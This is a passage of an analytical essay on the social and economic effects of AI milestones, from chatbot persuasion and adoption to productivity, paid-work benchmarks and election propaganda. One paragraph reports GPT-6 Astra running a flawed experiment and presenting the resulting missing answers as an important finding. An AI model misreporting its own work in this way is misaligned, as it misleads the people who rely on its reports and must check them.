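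None of these trials made some people attached to a chatbot and then tested whether it could change their opinions more easily. Attachment could plausibly have this effect, since messages from friends can be unusually persuasive. If so, trials with unfamiliar chatbots would underestimate the influence of a companion someone has talked to for a year.

### From paid conversations to a culture

The persuasion trials paid people to sit through a political conversation, and most of the people who took part in the trial against experts stayed for about a quarter of an hour. Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the effect per person and too little on the number of people reached. On average:

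shift in public opinion = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

If 2 per cent of voters agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot and each moves by 12.9 points, average opinion shifts by 0.26 points, of which only 0.04 remains after several months. An advertisement that moves each viewer by half a point but reaches 60 per cent of voters shifts the average by 0.3 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) included the cost of finding an audience and estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a language model, against $100 with traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but falls far short of giving it control of an electorate. The estimate predates the models that beat expert debaters, so the saving may now be larger.

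This calculation changes for a company that already has an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and the developers pay nothing extra for their attention. Hackenburg's group notes in the 2026 trial that developers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The company would then hold the power, at least as long as it controls what its models say. Rival chatbots that argue for different sides might cancel out much of each other's effect, but the trials didn't test this because each participant heard from only one persuader at a time.

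The trials therefore support the claim that a machine can now pass for a stranger in text and can influence some opinions and small decisions better than skilled people can by typing, which no game-playing program could do. Harari makes the stronger claim that machines will gain authority over institutions. To test it, researchers would have to follow people outside paid conversations. They could give free chatbot subscriptions to a random selection of towns or workplaces and compare them with similar places for a year or more, while participants went on hearing from friends, newspapers and competing chatbots. Researchers should record votes and donations, but it would be most informative to measure what people do when the chatbot's advice conflicts with that of their doctor, party or priest, and whether those who feel closest to the chatbot are the ones who follow it.

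## Use, work and the economy after each milestone

The trials measured what happens when researchers pay people to talk to a machine. The test of consequence also requires evidence of what people did without being paid, and there is a long record of this for the older milestones.

### What followed the earlier milestones

Deep Blue changed little outside chess. The New Atlantis' *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* describes how much human effort went into tuning the software specifically to beat Kasparov, which left IBM with little it could sell for other purposes. Within chess, free programs stronger than Deep Blue now run on phones, and players at every level use them to prepare openings and check their games.

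IBM tried much harder to make money from Watson, mainly in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors and then abandoned the project. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson health business.

AlexNet had much larger effects. Google bought its three creators' small company within months, and image recognition soon became part of photo search, face recognition, factory inspection and medical scanning. By 2025 the US regulator had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, mostly for radiology. Hospitals still compete to hire radiologists, although in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three, said that people should stop training them because networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a tool that detects one disease replaces only part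 of the reading.

AlphaGo changed how people play Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Move quality had changed little for decades but rose after AlphaGo's victories, and players more often chose moves that nobody had tried before. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, describing AI as an entity that nobody could defeat.

The match also affected governments. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Professors who had advised on the plan told The New York Times that AlphaGo had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. China had earlier AI programmes, and the United States had published its own AI strategy in 2016, so a similar plan was likely anyway. Still, AlphaGo seems to have hastened it, though the program could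 only play Go. A milestone can therefore have consequences by changing what people expect, even if it has no practical use.

AlphaFold 2 was little known to the public but important in daily laboratory work. DeepMind released the code and a database of predictions free of charge, and by late 2025 they had more than 3 million users in over 190 countries. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures, though part of the difference may be because more productive laboratories adopted the program sooner.

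### How many people use language models

No earlier milestone reached so many people so quickly. According to Chatellier, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) became part of the daily habits of a third of French users in less than three years, and of 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. In the United States, surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 per cent of adults under 65 used it in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Three years after their first mass-market products, personal computers had reached about 20 per cent and the internet about 30 per cent.

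People use the models mainly for ordinary tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, puts the chatbot's weekly users at 700 million in July 2025, or about a tenth of the world's adults. Nearly three-quarters of their messages were unrelated to work. Writing was the most common purpose of work messages, at 40 per cent, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text that the user supplied. These are language tasks, and their popularity is good evidence that ChatGPT's command of language attracted many of its users.

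Companies have adopted the models more slowly. Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In August 2025, more than half of American adults used generative AI at least sometimes, but Americans spent only 5.7 per cent of their working hours using it, according to surveys by Bick and co-authors.

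Revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because people rarely pay for something they have tried once and forgotten. At the end of November 2026, Fortune put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, citing The Wall Street Journal. This figure needs careful reading. A widely reported September estimate of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, according to Axios, and the lower figure had hardly changed in two months. But no company has earned anything comparable from a program that plays chess or Go.

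### Data centres and productivity

The clearest effect on the economy so far comes from building data centres, not from using language models. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that American spending on data centres and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, a larger share of the economy than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports:

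extra domestic spending = 1.3 − (0.75 × 1.3) ≈ 0.3 per cent of GDP

Furman then ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which also allows for changes such as higher interest rates, and again got a gain of about 0.3 per cent. Rising share prices make people feel richer, so they spend more. Including this effect brings the gain to 0.6 per cent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

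Earlier estimates were far larger because many ignored imports. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, cites Furman's own estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that Goldman Sachs economists later put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at "basically zero". To explain the difference, it gives the example of a shop that buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which adds only about $500 to American GDP.

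These figures don't measure how useful the models are. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Usefulness should appear in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, where Furman finds the signs "debatable and not large".

American labour productivity grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effects of adding equipment and of using workers and machines more intensively. Productivity grew 0.07 per cent by that measure. Carollo and colleagues add that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread.

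The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, argues in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, that productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering a "harvest phase". He reasons that firms first spend time and money on reorganising work, which the statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. The Economist's estimate for 2025 was 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average. Estimates of growth in 2025 differ too much for that year alone to settle the argument.

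The gains would be hard to see even if they were real. Users in Bick's survey reported saving time equal to 1.6 per cent of all working hours. If workers turned all of that time into extra output, productivity would have risen by about 1.6 per cent between ChatGPT's release and August 2025, or roughly 0.6 points a year. Annual productivity growth often changes by more than that for unrelated reasons, and workers probably spend some of the saved time on other things.

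In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note that experiments consistently find gains from AI on single tasks. But a programmer who writes code 10 per cent faster may not deliver 10 per cent more software, because testing or approval may take as long as before. They also compared three groups of industries with different levels of exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but the trends in all three were fairly steady over time, so the lead may have nothing to do with AI.

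Effects on jobs are also small so far. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing existing staff. The building boom has affected people more directly through prices. Demand from data centres has made memory chips more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues think such effects were large enough to raise overall inflation.

Language models may still become important to the economy. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, quotes the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 the internet would prove no more important to the economy than the fax machine. According to Smith, a productivity boom that the internet helped to cause was already under way when Krugman wrote. Economists can miss such a change while it is happening, though they can also think they see one when there is none.

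### Paid projects and office work

Giving the models work that somebody has paid for is a more direct test of their economic value. The Remote Labor Index, published by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including animation, architecture and product design. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the original professional's, and count it as a success only if a client would find it at least as good. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Judges rated 45.6 per cent of the failures as below professional quality and 35.7 per cent as incomplete or malformed.

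Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, the equivalent of about 99 projects. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent. In October 2025 the best models had been writing good English for years and still failed at nearly all of this work, so most of this large gain must come from something that developers added later, in training or in the software around the models.

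A client would still reject more than half of Fable's projects. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, calls the model "almost" a general intelligence, defined as being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But it acknowledges that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

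In its first round of testing AI models on its own work, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Every task would have needed revision or faced rejection if an employee had handed in the work.

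One of the failures shows why fluent work can be hard to use. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the set-up could easily have believed it. Someone competent must therefore check the whole report, which takes up some of the time the model saved.

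In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that no model met the standard for Epoch AI's employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better work by people.

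Epoch AI removes tasks that models can already do. In October it dropped making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Models will therefore always fall short on the tasks that remain, which makes the finding that no model passed any task less damning than it sounds. The average scores are more informative. Fable's rose from 65 to 82 per cent between the two rounds, though the marking may not have been comparable.

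### Elections, propaganda and courts

The first large test of Harari's warning came in 2024, when countries with about half of the world's people held national elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists then at Princeton, reviewed 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI-generated newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. In the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

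These counts cover public posts, so they miss private conversations, where the trials give the strongest evidence of influence. A survey by the British government's AI Security Institute found that, in the week before the country's 2024 election, 13 per cent of eligible voters used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. In follow-up experiments, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as an internet search did. That influence is more benign than Harari feared, although it still gives a few companies a say in what many voters read.

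By October 2026, propagandists had much better tools. OpenAI said that month that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, according to The Record. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its staff were apparently local people who did not know whom they were working for. Some of the campaign's claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

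In both campaigns, the AI-generated text had the most effect when it appeared to come from a person or institution with some standing. That fits the objection to Harari that authority depends on more than eloquence, but ChatGPT can also help to fake that standing, which weakens the objection. OpenAI can report only on campaigns that use its own products and that it has caught, so more successful ones may be missing from its reports.

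Nobody can yet check Harari's forecast about the 2028 presidential race, so courts are a better test of the claim that AI will take over institutions made of words. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, and judges elsewhere have since punished many others for the same mistake. These cases show that lawyers have submitted a lot of convincing AI-written text, but that judges still decide what counts as law, though they could delegate some of that authority to AI in the future.

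### Whether organisations or abilities set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of progress in the models will. Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and risks to patients. They want people to ask how testing could become faster without becoming less safe, rather than treat the delay as a reason to dismiss AI.

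*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rebuild the factories around the new source of power. On this view, a better model makes less difference to a hospital than changes to liability rules, training and the division of work.

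The reply is that language removes the need to learn how to operate a technology, which slowed earlier ones. The New Atlantis describes this from experience with Cyc, the project that stored common-sense facts by hand. Cyc could answer questions that Google could not, such as how tall the president was when John F. Kennedy was born, but the user first had to translate each question into a formal language. With ChatGPT, anyone can ask in ordinary words without taking a training course.

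The record supports both sides, because they describe different steps in adoption. Individuals adopted chatbots faster than they had adopted computers, as the reply predicts. Organisations still use AI for a small share of their work, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect. A clerk can start using ChatGPT in a minute, but before a bank lets it approve loans, somebody has to connect it to the bank's records, test it, and decide who is responsible when it is wrong.

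Besides slow organisations, another possible explanation, suggested by Hong and colleagues, is that the economic effects have been small because output that meets 65 per cent of requirements still needs a person to check and repair it. Once a model meets the full standard for a task, people hand the task over to it, as Epoch AI did with its charts. If Hong and colleagues are right, employers have been sensible to wait, and the effects could grow quickly as models meet the standard for more tasks.

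Kapoor and colleagues also accept that the models have a serious weakness. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their first tests. The disagreement is about what would happen if that weakness disappeared. A good test would be to measure how long different employers take to hand over tasks that models already do to a professional standard. Epoch AI handed over such tasks almost at once, but it is a small group of AI researchers and faces few of the rules that bind a hospital.

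### Language, price and investment

ChatGPT understood ordinary language, had a wide range of uses, and was available free on a simple web page. Earlier milestones combined these features differently, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each one mattered.

| System | Understood ordinary language | Free to the public | Did many tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs on phones | No | Yes | No | Changed how people study chess |
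| Watson | Yes | No | No | Disappointing sales in medicine |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | Yes | No | Became a common tool in biology |
| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Yes | No | Yes, unevenly | Interested mostly developers and researchers |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reached 700 million weekly users by July 2025 |

A free program for one task can spread quickly within its field, as chess programs and AlphaFold 2 did, but not beyond the people who need that task done. Watson could handle language but lacked breadth, and it was not widely used. GPT-3 had both language and breadth, but it was neither free nor easy to access, and few people used it. We can't properly separate the causes by comparing five systems that also differed in quality, but the comparison is evidence against explaining ChatGPT's popularity by language alone or by price alone.

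Price also weakens the comparison with personal computers. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that a household had to spend a large sum on its first computer, while trying a chatbot costs nothing. Chatbots therefore spread faster partly because people could use them cheaply on computers and phones they already owned.

Investors pay for part of that access. In the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Much of this money pays for research and training rather than for answering users, but someone eventually has to cover it. If investors stopped funding the losses, companies might raise prices or limit free use, and people would use the models less. Cheaper computing makes this less likely, and Soto and colleagues show that the cost of a given amount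 of computing on the leading chips has fallen steeply.

ChatGPT's success also led to some of the investment in AI. Furman calculates that seven companies supplying the AI boom account for about two-fifths of the rise in American share values since ChatGPT's release. Investors saw millions of people using a chatbot and paid for larger models, which then attracted more users. AlphaGo had a similar but much smaller effect on Chinese policy by persuading officials that AI was worth a lot of money. In both cases people were spending on what they expected AI to do later, so the amount they spent is poor evidence of what AI has already done.
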